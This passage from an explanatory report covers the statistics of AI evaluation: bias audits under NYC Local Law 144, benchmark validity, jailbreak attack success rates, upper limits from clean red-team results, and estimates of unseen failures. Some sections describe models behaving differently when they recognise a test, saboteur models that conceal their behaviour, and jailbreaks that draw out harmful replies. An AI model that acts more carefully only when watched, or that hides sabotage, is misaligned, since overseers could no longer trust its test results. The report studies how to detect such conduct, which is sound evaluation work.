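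The null hypothesis works like a burden of proof in court. In the calculation above, the maker has to show that the assistant is good enough. A regulator might instead have to show that it is not, in which case the null hypothesis is that the true rate is at least 95 per cent. The same 5 per cent rule then gives these results:

| Cases right, out of 500 | Has the maker shown that the assistant is good enough? | Has the regulator shown that it is not? |
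|---|---|---|
| 484 or more | Yes | No |
| 467 to 483 | No | No |
| 466 or fewer | No | Yes |

For any score in the middle row, whichever side has the burden of proof loses. A company can avoid this statistical argument by passing every assistant that gets at least 475 cases right, but it would pass about a fifth of assistants whose true rate was 94 per cent.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the stricter burden to dangerous abilities. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* argues that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something, but seldom rigorous evidence that it can't do it at a rate that matters for policy. In their test, evaluators may conclude that a model's true success rate is below a safety threshold only if the number of successes is low enough for the number of trials. They also derive a procedure for sequential testing, which needs its own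 rules because someone who checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as they look favourable will reach a false conclusion more often than the stated 5 per cent.

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the physicians wrote 50 basic cases and made ten versions of each, the assistant might miss all ten versions of a case for the same reason. The 500 cases might then provide little more information than 50.

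Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 published safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions, typically with no confidence interval (the range of true values that would fit the data reasonably well). They also object when developers call such a proportion the "probability" of unsafe behaviour, and prefer "observed frequency" because the proportion describes the model's replies to one set of prompts.

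### The impact ratio

In employment, disparate impact means that a practice selects people from some groups less often than others, whether or not anyone intended the difference. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Bogen says that employment tests generally check whether this ratio falls below 80 per cent, and that later legal challenges generally require tests of statistical significance as well.

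These two standards can disagree. Suppose the hiring tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 33 of 150 from another. The selection rates are 30 and 22 per cent, and the impact ratio is 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73, so the tool falls below the four-fifths mark. To test for significance, an auditor takes as the null hypothesis that the tool selects both groups at the same underlying rate. The best estimate of this rate is 93 out of 350, or 0.266. The auditor then divides the observed difference by the variation that chance would typically produce:

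z = (0.30 − 0.22) ÷ √[0.266 × 0.734 × (1/200 + 1/150)] ≈ 1.7

The p-value is about 0.09, above the usual 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant.

The four-fifths rule measures the size of a disparity, and the significance test assesses whether chance could explain it. With so few applicants, neither is reliable. If the tool treated both groups identically, chance would push the ratio below four fifths in roughly one audit in five. If the true rates were 30 and 22 per cent, the significance test would detect the difference only about 39 per cent of the time. To raise this to 80 per cent, the auditor would need about 470 applicants in each group.

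The standards can also disagree in the other direction when there are many applicants:

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 150 | 30% and 22% | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 400 and 300 | 30% and 22% | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 30% and 27% | 0.90 | Below 0.00001 |

The tool in the last row passes the four-fifths rule, although it almost certainly selects one group less often than the other. If it had selected both groups at the higher rate, it would have selected another 300 people from the group with the lower rate.

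A better report would give the ratio with its uncertainty. For the smallest set of applicants, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to 1.06. The tool may be selecting one group half as often as the other, or selecting both at the same rate, and the auditor needs more data to find out which. In a statistics primer for fairness audits, Wang (2026) recommends always reporting each group's size and calculating an interval for the gap itself. Comparing separate intervals for the two groups can mislead. In the second row of the table, the interval for the gap runs from 1.5 to 14.5 percentage points, which excludes zero, but the intervals for the two selection rates overlap slightly, at around 26 per cent, which might suggest no real difference.

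Missing information about applicants adds uncertainty that the usual confidence interval doesn't account for. Suppose another 50 people applied to the smallest employer without stating their group, and the tool selected 12 of them. Depending on which groups they belong to, the ratio could be as low as 0.52, or the group that seemed worse off could have the higher selection rate.

### Disputes over uncertainty

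An auditor who knows the data can often find a test that gives the desired answer. In the first hiring example, the p-value of 0.09 comes from a test for a difference in either direction. A test only for discrimination against the second group gives 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Either test may be defensible, but choosing between them after seeing the results is p-hacking, which means manipulating an analysis to get a significant result. Bogen points out that courts and agencies may lack the expertise to notice this.

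Comparing many groups can also produce false alarms, even when the auditor is honest. If a fair tool undergoes 20 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so a p-value would have to be below 0.0025 to count as significant. This makes it harder to detect real discrimination, especially against small groups, so an auditor may do better to choose a few important comparisons beforehand.

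An outside reviewer assessed whether Upstart, a lending company, complied with fair-lending principles. The reviewer wanted to determine whether another lending model could reduce disparities while predicting as accurately as a baseline. According to Bogen, the reviewer and the company reached an impasse over the method because they disagreed about how to account for statistical uncertainty.

Suppose the baseline model predicts repayment correctly for 90.0 per cent of borrowers and the fairer model for 89.6 per cent, and the difference is uncertain by 0.5 percentage points either way. One expert could say that the test found no significant difference, so the models are equally accurate. Another could reply that the fairer model may be 0.9 points worse, so nobody has shown that they are equal. The second expert has the better argument, because a weak test's failure to find a difference is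 not evidence of equality. But the dispute would be much easier to settle if they had agreed beforehand how much accuracy the lender was willing to lose. If the limit was one point, the fairer model would qualify.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* made calculating the impact ratio a legal requirement. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers complied, describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, the law has applied to private employers and city agencies in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion.

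DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists employers' main duties under the law: have an independent audit every year, publish it, and tell candidates that they use an automated employment decision tool. The city can fine employers that don't comply. The list doesn't include a requirement to reach an impact ratio of 0.8. The law therefore specifies most of the measurement but leaves the threshold and the decision largely to people who read the audit, such as applicants and lawyers.

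*Null Compliance* avoids the law's term "bias audit" because the audits measure only disparate impact, and only for race and gender. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could have perfect ratios. The study also examines how much discretion the law leaves to employers. This matters because outsiders who find no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law or using tools the law doesn't cover.

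The city has also had trouble telling the difference. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. A summary on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the department had particular trouble identifying violations by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit.

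A company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives some of the audit's figures. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The department had received two complaints in two years, which is poor evidence that employers were complying, since applicants can hardly complain about a tool that nobody has told them about.

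Enforcement may now improve. DCI Consulting says the city agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November advice to clients, describes a department with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. These changes make it easier for the department to find violations, but they don't show that it has found more or that employers' tools have become fairer.

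Illinois's amended Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, instead prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). An Illinois employer therefore can't satisfy the law by publishing a poor ratio. However, a rule about effects gives companies less notice of exactly what to measure, and somebody still has to choose a method when a case arises.

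### Tests that changed products

Published tests can lead companies to act even when no law requires it. The best-known example in AI is Gender Shades, a study of commercial systems that identified gender from pictures of faces. Gender Shades compared error rates for groups defined by both gender and skin tone. Pooling the groups could have hidden a serious fault. A system that errs on 1 per cent of 900 faces and 30 per cent of another 100 has an overall error rate of only 3.9 per cent.

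According to Bogen, Raji and Buolamwini say in a later article that this approach led three major providers to reduce the disparities substantially. It probably helped that a company could calculate error rates for the same groups and show that they had fallen. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway as the technology developed, so comparing these companies with providers that the original study did not examine would give stronger evidence of the approach's effect.

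The study's metric was much narrower than the worries about the harms of facial analysis that, according to Bogen, motivated the work. A company can remove every difference in accuracy without addressing the objections that nobody should classify people's gender from their faces, or that police may misuse a more accurate system.

A legal settlement can connect a metric more directly to a consequence. The US Department of Justice challenged Meta, claiming that its system for choosing who sees housing advertisements discriminated against some users. The settlement required Meta to hire an outside reviewer to verify that the system complied with agreed metrics. This arrangement has two advantages over Local Law 144: the parties had negotiated the standard beforehand, and the authorities already knew which company was under review. But it covers only one company and required a legal challenge.

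### When a score does not support the claim

A test can meet all the statistical requirements and still have poor construct validity. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) suggests checking for this problem by asking what exactly the claim is, what the evaluators tested, and whether the two match.

If the health assistant's maker claims that the assistant protects people in an emergency, the claim goes further than the test, which measured only whether the assistant recognised emergencies that physicians had described. The company could run a trial with ordinary users, or it could narrow the claim to "the assistant recognised 96 per cent of clearly described emergencies", which the test supports.

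Salaudeen and colleagues apply their questions to GPQA, a respected science benchmark, and argue that people often cite it to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. This can happen even if the benchmark's makers did nothing wrong. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer difficult science questions of that type, but anyone who presents it as proof of general reasoning ability is claiming something broader than the benchmark tested.

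Evaluators can look for gaps of this kind before they publish. They can test whether the score predicts anything outside the test. For example, they can check if versions of the assistant with better scores miss fewer emergencies in real conversations. Bogen recommends involving the people affected when choosing a metric and interpreting its results. Patients might ask that a reply count only if it also says where to go.

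### Faulty items and scoring

Errors in the items can make a good threshold unreachable. If 30 of the 500 emergencies are not really emergencies, an assistant that correctly reassures the patients in those cases can score at most 94 per cent and will fail, while a less careful assistant that sends everyone to hospital will pass. One remedy is to have physicians who did not write the cases answer them independently. The evaluators should also examine cases that every strong system gets "wrong", since the answer key may be at fault. But if they check only failures, they will find errors that lowered scores and miss those that raised them, so they should also check a random sample of successes.

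The scoring rule can also discard important information. Telling someone with a heart attack to rest until morning is worse than telling them to ring their doctor, but pass-or-fail scoring gives both replies the same result. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or policies on AI use. A five-point scale does not solve the problem by itself, because it may be unclear whether a reply rated 4 is twice as harmful as one rated 2.

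Calculations made after scoring also need checking. Yu and colleagues estimate exposure at about 0.0115 for violence and extremism and 0.0012 for sexual content. But their formula, applied to the refusal rates and query frequencies printed beside these results, gives about 0.0015 and 0.0090, which would make sexual content the more common problem. The published estimates appear to be mistaken, and a company that used them to set priorities might work on the wrong category first. Readers can find such errors only when researchers publish the underlying rates, as Yu and colleagues did.

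### Contamination and saturation

A model may have seen the test during training, a problem known as contamination. Bogen notes that evaluators generally have few guarantees against it. The risk grows as developers train models on more of the internet, where people publish and discuss test questions. A contaminated score may partly measure memory. If the 500 emergency cases have been online for a year, the assistant may recognise the case of the gardener with a sore jaw but be unable to recognise a heart attack in another patient.

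Keeping the cases secret is the most direct protection, and MLCommons does this with the prompts for its official grades. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty items. A compromise is to have the physicians write 1,000 cases, then publish a random half and keep the rest private. Because the split is random, the two halves should be about equally difficult. If the assistant scores 96 per cent on the public half and 88 per cent on the private half, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Yu and colleagues recommend checking for contamination and tracking how long a test remains valid, since private questions can also leak.

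Tests also become less useful as systems improve. A test is saturated when the best systems all score close to the maximum, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Two assistants that miss two and four of the 500 emergencies score 99.6 and 99.2 per cent, and the difference could easily be chance. Evaluators can add harder cases, such as emergencies with unusual symptoms, but they should keep some of the old ones so that they can compare new scores with earlier results.

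Saturation is a reason to drop a test from rankings, but not always from safety checks, which enforce a minimum. If every assistant on the market recognises a textbook stroke, the test no longer helps identify the best one, but a regulator would still want to know if next year's version of an assistant failed it.

### Optimising for the metric

Once a score has consequences, people have a reason to improve it in the easiest way. The employer in the first hiring example could reject five more applicants from the favoured group. That group's selection rate would fall from 30 to 27.5 per cent, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.73 to exactly 0.80, but applicants in the other group would be no more likely to get an interview.

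The health assistant could score 100 per cent on the 500 emergencies by advising everyone to seek urgent care. In real use, emergencies might make up 100 of every 10,000 conversations. If the assistant sent even a fifth of the other 9,900 users to hospital, it would cause 1,980 unnecessary visits, which could delay treatment for people who needed it. The evaluators should therefore add non-emergency cases and set a second threshold for them.

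Using more metrics makes this kind of gaming harder but doesn't prevent it, because developers can optimise for several metrics at once. Bogen warns that improving a metric can distract an organisation from the root causes of a problem and can make the metric lose its meaning. Yu and colleagues make a related point about proxies, the observable quantities that stand in for a harm. They note that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm its replies do. Evaluators can periodically check whether the score and the harm still move together. If the assistant's test results improve for a year while late arrivals at hospital do not fall, its maker may have been optimising for the wrong measure.

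Bogen also asks evaluators to record relevant problems that fall outside the test. A physician scoring the 500 cases might notice that the assistant addresses every nurse as a woman. The scoring rule doesn't cover this, so the form should have a space to record it.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness can distort the results of a specific test even when its cases have never leaked. Test cases often resemble one another and differ from ordinary messages. A tidy paragraph that gives a patient's age, symptoms and medical history looks like an exam question, and a model that recognises it as a test might be more careful than it would be with a user who types "chest feels weird lol".

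Evaluators can study this by presenting the same medical facts in both styles. Suppose the assistant catches 245 of 250 emergencies written as exam cases, but only 225 when the same emergencies are written as casual messages. The gap may exist because casual messages are harder to understand. A more direct experiment would change something medically irrelevant, such as by adding a line that says the conversation is part of an evaluation. If this line alone makes the assistant more careful, its ordinary test score probably overstates how careful it is with users.

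Finding no change would be weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised the test in both conditions. More realistic cases reduce this risk. Evaluators can also score a sample of real conversations after release, with users' permission. This avoids artificial cases, but by then the assistant may already have given somebody bad advice.

### Comparing attack success rates

Red teams often summarise their work with an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produced a harmful reply. Developers use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another or that a new safeguard works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these claims have no sound basis, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly.

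If 65 per cent of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40 per cent on the old one, researchers have some reason to prefer the new one. Nobody would compare three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. Yet mismatched comparisons like this are common in studies of jailbreaks, which are techniques for altering a harmful request so that a model will comply with it.

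Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the quantities researchers are trying to estimate to be comparable. To define such a quantity, researchers have to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacks are about, how to combine several attempts into one result, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. The second, measurement validity, requires the observed rates to estimate those quantities accurately.

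The rule for combining attempts can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose every harmful request to one system succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The success rate is 10 per cent if attackers try each request once and 65 per cent if they try ten times and count any success. Suppose that on a second system, one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do. Its rate is 10 per cent after either one attempt or ten. A developer who compared the systems after a single attempt would think they were equally safe, although a persistent attacker would succeed with many more requests on the first.

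Chouldechova and colleagues found a related pattern when they tested 100 harmful prompts while varying the model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. Reporting only the average would have hidden this change.

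The choice of requests can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose system A gives harmful help with 10 per cent of requests about weapons and 40 per cent of those about fraud, while system B does so with 15 and 45 per cent. B is worse on both subjects. But if 80 per cent of A's test requests are about fraud and 80 per cent of B's are about weapons, the overall rates are 34 per cent for A and 21 per cent for B, so A looks worse. Testing more requests in the same proportions would make both figures more precise without making the comparison fairer.

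Researchers often use another AI model to judge whether an attack has succeeded, and its mistakes may affect one system more than another. Suppose two systems each produce harmful replies 20 per cent of the time, and the judge catches 90 per cent of these. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the first system's harmless replies and 25 per cent of the second's, perhaps because the second explains at length what it is refusing to do. The reported success rates are then 26 and 38 per cent. People can label a sample of each system's replies by hand to estimate the judge's errors and correct for them:

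true rate = (reported rate − share of harmless replies flagged) ÷ (share of harmful replies caught − share of harmless replies flagged)

This gives 20 per cent for both systems. The correction assumes that the people labelling the replies are right and agree on what "harmful" means. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a definition can be precise but useless, such as one that counts a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Many jailbreak studies equate refusing a harmful request with being safe, which is more sensible but still open to dispute. Under that definition, a model would improve its score by refusing to tell a worried parent which household chemicals are dangerous to mix.

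## What each kind of result can prove

One reproduced failure proves that the failure can happen. A test on a sample of inputs can support a claim about how often it happens for inputs like those in the sample. No finite amount of testing can prove that it never happens, so evaluators can show at most that it is probably rarer than some stated figure. If a developer reports an attack success rate of 2 per cent, a critic publishes one alarming conversation, and a third team reports finding nothing wrong, all three may therefore be describing the same system accurately.

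### One failure and a failure rate

Repeatedly getting a young adult's dose for an elderly patient in new conversations proves that the health assistant makes this mistake, at least in that version and when asked in that way. The maker still can't tell whether the mistake affects one elderly patient in ten or one in a million, because the interpreter chose her questions to bring it out.

To support a rate, evaluators have to say what they counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a single-author preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec, gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Four of 328 prompts produced a response that was more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95 per cent interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses,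 and didn't state how many of these were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the share of harmful responses was between 0.24 and 1.2 per cent. Users would probably want the share of responses rather than of prompts, because responses are what they receive.

Collecting more responses per prompt can reveal many more prompts that fail, even when the share of responses that fail barely changes. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, an independent preprint, put 5,694 prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50 per cent with five responses per prompt and 7.54 per cent with 150, but the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that had produced no unsafe responses after five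 tries, 16 per cent produced at least one in the deeper test.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B produced one response to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. Across 10,000 varied responses per request, it answered 74 per cent of the requests harmfully at least once. The number of samples could also change which model looked safer. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request.

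Some of these late failures may be scoring errors. If an AI judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, then over 10,000 responses per request it would flag at least one response to 63 per cent of the requests that a model always handled safely. The judge can't have erred that often on every model, because only 17.9 per cent of the requests to Olmo 3 7B ever produced a flagged response. The judge used by Broadwater and Broadwater agreed with one of the two authors on 80 per cent of 200 responses. That is adequate for estimating a rough overall rate, but somebody should read the flagged responses before claiming a one-in-10,000 failure.

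Broadwater and Broadwater also trained a program on the first five responses to predict which of the clean-looking prompts were riskiest. Retesting the top tenth found 25 per cent of Qwen's hidden failures, whereas a random tenth would find 10 per cent. This helps evaluators find more failures, but they can't use the failure rate among the chosen prompts as an estimate for all prompts, because they chose those prompts for their predicted risk.

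### When testers find nothing

Suppose a system fails on a share p of inputs. It handles one random input properly with probability 1 − p, and it handles n independent inputs properly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on p after a clean test, evaluators look for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

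The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model handles all of them safely, the 95 per cent upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. If the rate were any higher, the test would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time.

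Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, when they asked what one can conclude from a medical study in which no patient suffers a given complication. Kaur bases the argument on their result and claims no new mathematics. The table gives the probability that a system passes a test with no failures. Recalculating the figures gives the values Kaur prints.

| True failure rate | 250 inputs | 520 inputs | 2,100 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
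|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A model that gives harmful responses at a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59 per cent chance of giving none across 520 prompts. More common failures take far fewer prompts to exclude. To keep the chance of a clean result below 5 per cent, evaluators need 299 prompts if the true rate is 1 in 100, and 2,995 if it is 1 in 1,000.

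Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more data than putting an upper limit on the harm rate of one. Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, and the standard formula gives the same number. A developer whose model produces no harmful responses to 520 prompts can reasonably claim that the model's harm rate on such prompts is below 0.6 per cent, but would need far more data to claim that a new safeguard had halved that rate.

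All of these figures assume independent inputs. When prompts come in families of similar prompts, statisticians often divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ measures how strongly its members tend to succeed or fail together. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 and ρ is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from 0.57 per cent to about 2 per cent. This adjustment is approximate, and Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary limit alongside one from a statistical model of the families.

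*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screen for AI agents that design DNA, reports a clean result in a useful form. The screen refused none of 288 legitimate research requests. The paper gives an upper limit of 1.03 per cent for the refusal rate on such requests and states that this limit depends on the requests being independent.

More testing lowers the limit but never brings it to zero, so developers have to decide what to do about dangers they can't exclude. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models would give such help, but they treated the uncertainty as reason enough to act, which is sensible when a missed danger could be catastrophic.

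### When a clean result outweighs a failure

An upper limit doesn't say how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur approaches this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. In the main example, one hypothesis is that the harm rate is some figure p, and the other is that it is half of p. After n prompts, the ratios are:

no failures: [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

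one failure: 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

The result is evidence for the higher rate if the ratio is above 1 and for the lower rate if it is below 1. The odds someone should give the higher rate after the test are their odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The table shows the results for 520 prompts.

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
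| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.2 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

Kaur gives the figures in every row except the third, in bits (base-2 logarithms), and they are correct. The two results are equally strong evidence when p = 0.133 per cent. Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure when p is above that rate, and weaker when p is below it.

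The conclusion is true but easy to misread. At 1 per cent, a single failure in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five failures and the lower rate two or three, so one failure is fewer than either predicts. Both results then favour the lower rate, and zero failures favours it more strongly. A clean result outweighs a single failure that favours the higher rate only when p is between about 0.133 and 0.267 per cent, and in that range the clean result shifts the odds by a factor of two at most. Kaur notes that a single failure begins to favour the lower rate above this range, but the abstract omits this, and a developer could quote it as if a clean benchmark cancelled out a known failure.

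Both hypotheses also assume that the model fails sometimes. They are useful for deciding whether a safeguard has halved a harm rate. But one reproduced example is enough to show that a model can produce working instructions for a weapon, however many other attempts produce none.

The required number of prompts depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds between the two rates and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should want a clean result to shift the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts if the rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, 9,204 if both rates are a tenth as high, and 92,097 if they are a hundredth as high. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't double the odds when the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For dangers that rare, Kaur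 recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

### One campaign is one trial

When an expert tries 100 prompts and bases each on the last reply, the prompts are not independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would need a different searcher, starting again without the first one's notes. If a team of emergency doctors spends a week trying to make the health assistant overlook a stroke and fails, they have one clean trial, for which the formula above gives an upper limit of 95 per cent.

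A search that finds nothing still provides evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a fault if one existed. Suppose a search finds a serious fault in 90 per cent of assistants that have one, and wrongly reports one in 10 per cent of acceptable assistants. Finding nothing is then nine times as likely with an acceptable assistant as with a faulty one. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to give equally strong evidence for a harm rate of 0.05 per cent over one of 0.1 per cent.

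A campaign that finds something in almost every system is much less informative. If it reports serious faults in 90 per cent of faulty assistants and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, finding nothing is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable assistant as with a faulty one. Five such campaigns, all finding nothing, would raise the ratio to 7.6 to 1, which is still weaker evidence than one campaign of the more discriminating kind would give. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. Kaur's calculations are right, but a caption wrongly puts the difference in evidence between the five campaigns and the single one at two orders of magnitude, although the printed values are 2.92 and 3.17 bits.

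Evaluators need a positive control to learn how often a procedure finds a fault. The maker of the health assistant could train a copy to overlook strokes in patients who mention migraine, then ask doctors who don't know about the fault to examine it. If they find nothing wrong with the copy, then finding nothing wrong with the real assistant is only weak evidence that it has no faults.

Researchers already use this approach for narrower measurements. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines methods for changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. It presents its positive controls before its negative findings, because readers can't interpret a failed check until they know that something can pass it. For *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers simulated each main measurement before testing a real model, both with no effect present and with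 a planted effect of known size. Three of these simulations led them to change the study's design.

Evaluators also need negative controls, which are systems or inputs without the failure. A screen that refused every request would stop all attacks but be useless to researchers. *BioFirewall* therefore reports how the screen treated harmless material. The screen wrongly flagged 6.8 per cent of genes with no known hazard, which a count of blocked attacks would not have shown.

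A small number of controls gives only a rough estimate of an auditor's error rates. In the sabotage game run by Treutlein and colleagues, the auditor identified all three saboteurs and cleared both benign models. But an auditor who caught only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, clearing two benign models shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 78 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an audit catches at least 90 per cent of such saboteurs, an auditor would have to examine 29 and catch them all.

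The controls also have to resemble the dangerous models the search is meant to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that models which freely confess are trivial to detect and poor stand-ins for models that conceal what they are doing. A search tested only on such models would look more sensitive than it is. The same problem arises if the real model recognises tests and the control doesn't.

### Estimating what a search missed

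A positive control shows whether a search can find a particular fault, but not how many other faults it missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest after seeing only some of them. They count the species they saw only once, because a high count suggests that others remain unseen.

Suppose the health assistant's maker runs 200 independent sessions, and testers sort the failures into 40 types. Twelve types appeared in only one session, and eight appeared in exactly two. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next session shows a new type is:

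12 / 200 = 6 per cent

This follows from setting aside each session in turn and checking whether the other 199 had already revealed its type of failure. If each session shows at most one type, the 12 sessions with the single sightings each show a type that the other 199 missed. Someone who had run only the other 199 would therefore have found a new type in the next session in about 6 per cent of cases. If a session can show several types, the expected number of new types per session is about 0.06, and the chance of seeing at least one is slightly lower than 6 per cent.

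According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working on it with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where they were trying to break enemy codes.

Chao's estimate concerns how many types there are altogether:

40 + 12² / (2 × 8) = 49

The formula estimates the number of unseen types from the ratio of types seen once to types seen twice. Statisticians treat 49 as an estimate of the minimum, because the formula would be about right if all the rare types were equally common, but usually some are rarer than others and less likely to be seen. If there are nine unseen types with a combined 6 per cent chance of appearing in a session, each would turn up about once in 150 sessions on average.

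These estimates are less precise than they look. A standard approximation for large samples gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 11 per cent for the chance of a new type. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a stricter guarantee that holds for any mixture of types, but with 200 sessions it only puts the Good–Turing estimate within about 36 percentage points of the true value, 95 per cent of the time. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take more than 10,000 sessions.

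The estimates also depend on how people sort the failures. If a second sorter decided that six of the 12 single sightings belonged to types already seen in many sessions, the testers would have 34 types, six of them seen once. The estimated chance of a new type would fall to 3 per cent and Chao's estimate to about 36, even though the assistant and the transcripts were the same.

Adaptive search is a more serious problem because both methods assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. When the interpreter discovers that the assistant confuses the writer with the patient, she spends the next ten conversations investigating this. The fault then appears many times, which makes the search look more complete than it is. The opposite happens when an organiser tells testers not to repeat known failures. Nearly every type then appears only once, which makes it look as if almost everything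 remains undiscovered.

One solution is to let people explore freely first, then run a separate set of sessions in which they share no notes and don't change their plans. Another is to allow some adaptation but keep the draws independent. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes a search that repeatedly chooses among several sources, using a separate Good–Turing estimate for each to decide where to look next. A red team could do something similar with AI agents that start afresh from different instructions. In either case, the estimates cover only failures that such sessions could reveal, so if none of the testers speaks Vietnamese, they will miss faults that appear only in that language.

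Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI, but for other purposes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the Good–Turing estimate to analyze false answers mathematically. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a language model could name beyond those it has already named. The paper uses a smoothed version of the Good–Turing estimate because the original varies too much from sample to sample. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), researchers asked one model the same question 15 times and estimated how many meanings had not yet appeared in its answers. Chao's estimate overpredicted how many new meanings would appear in the next few answers because it estimates the total number of meanings.

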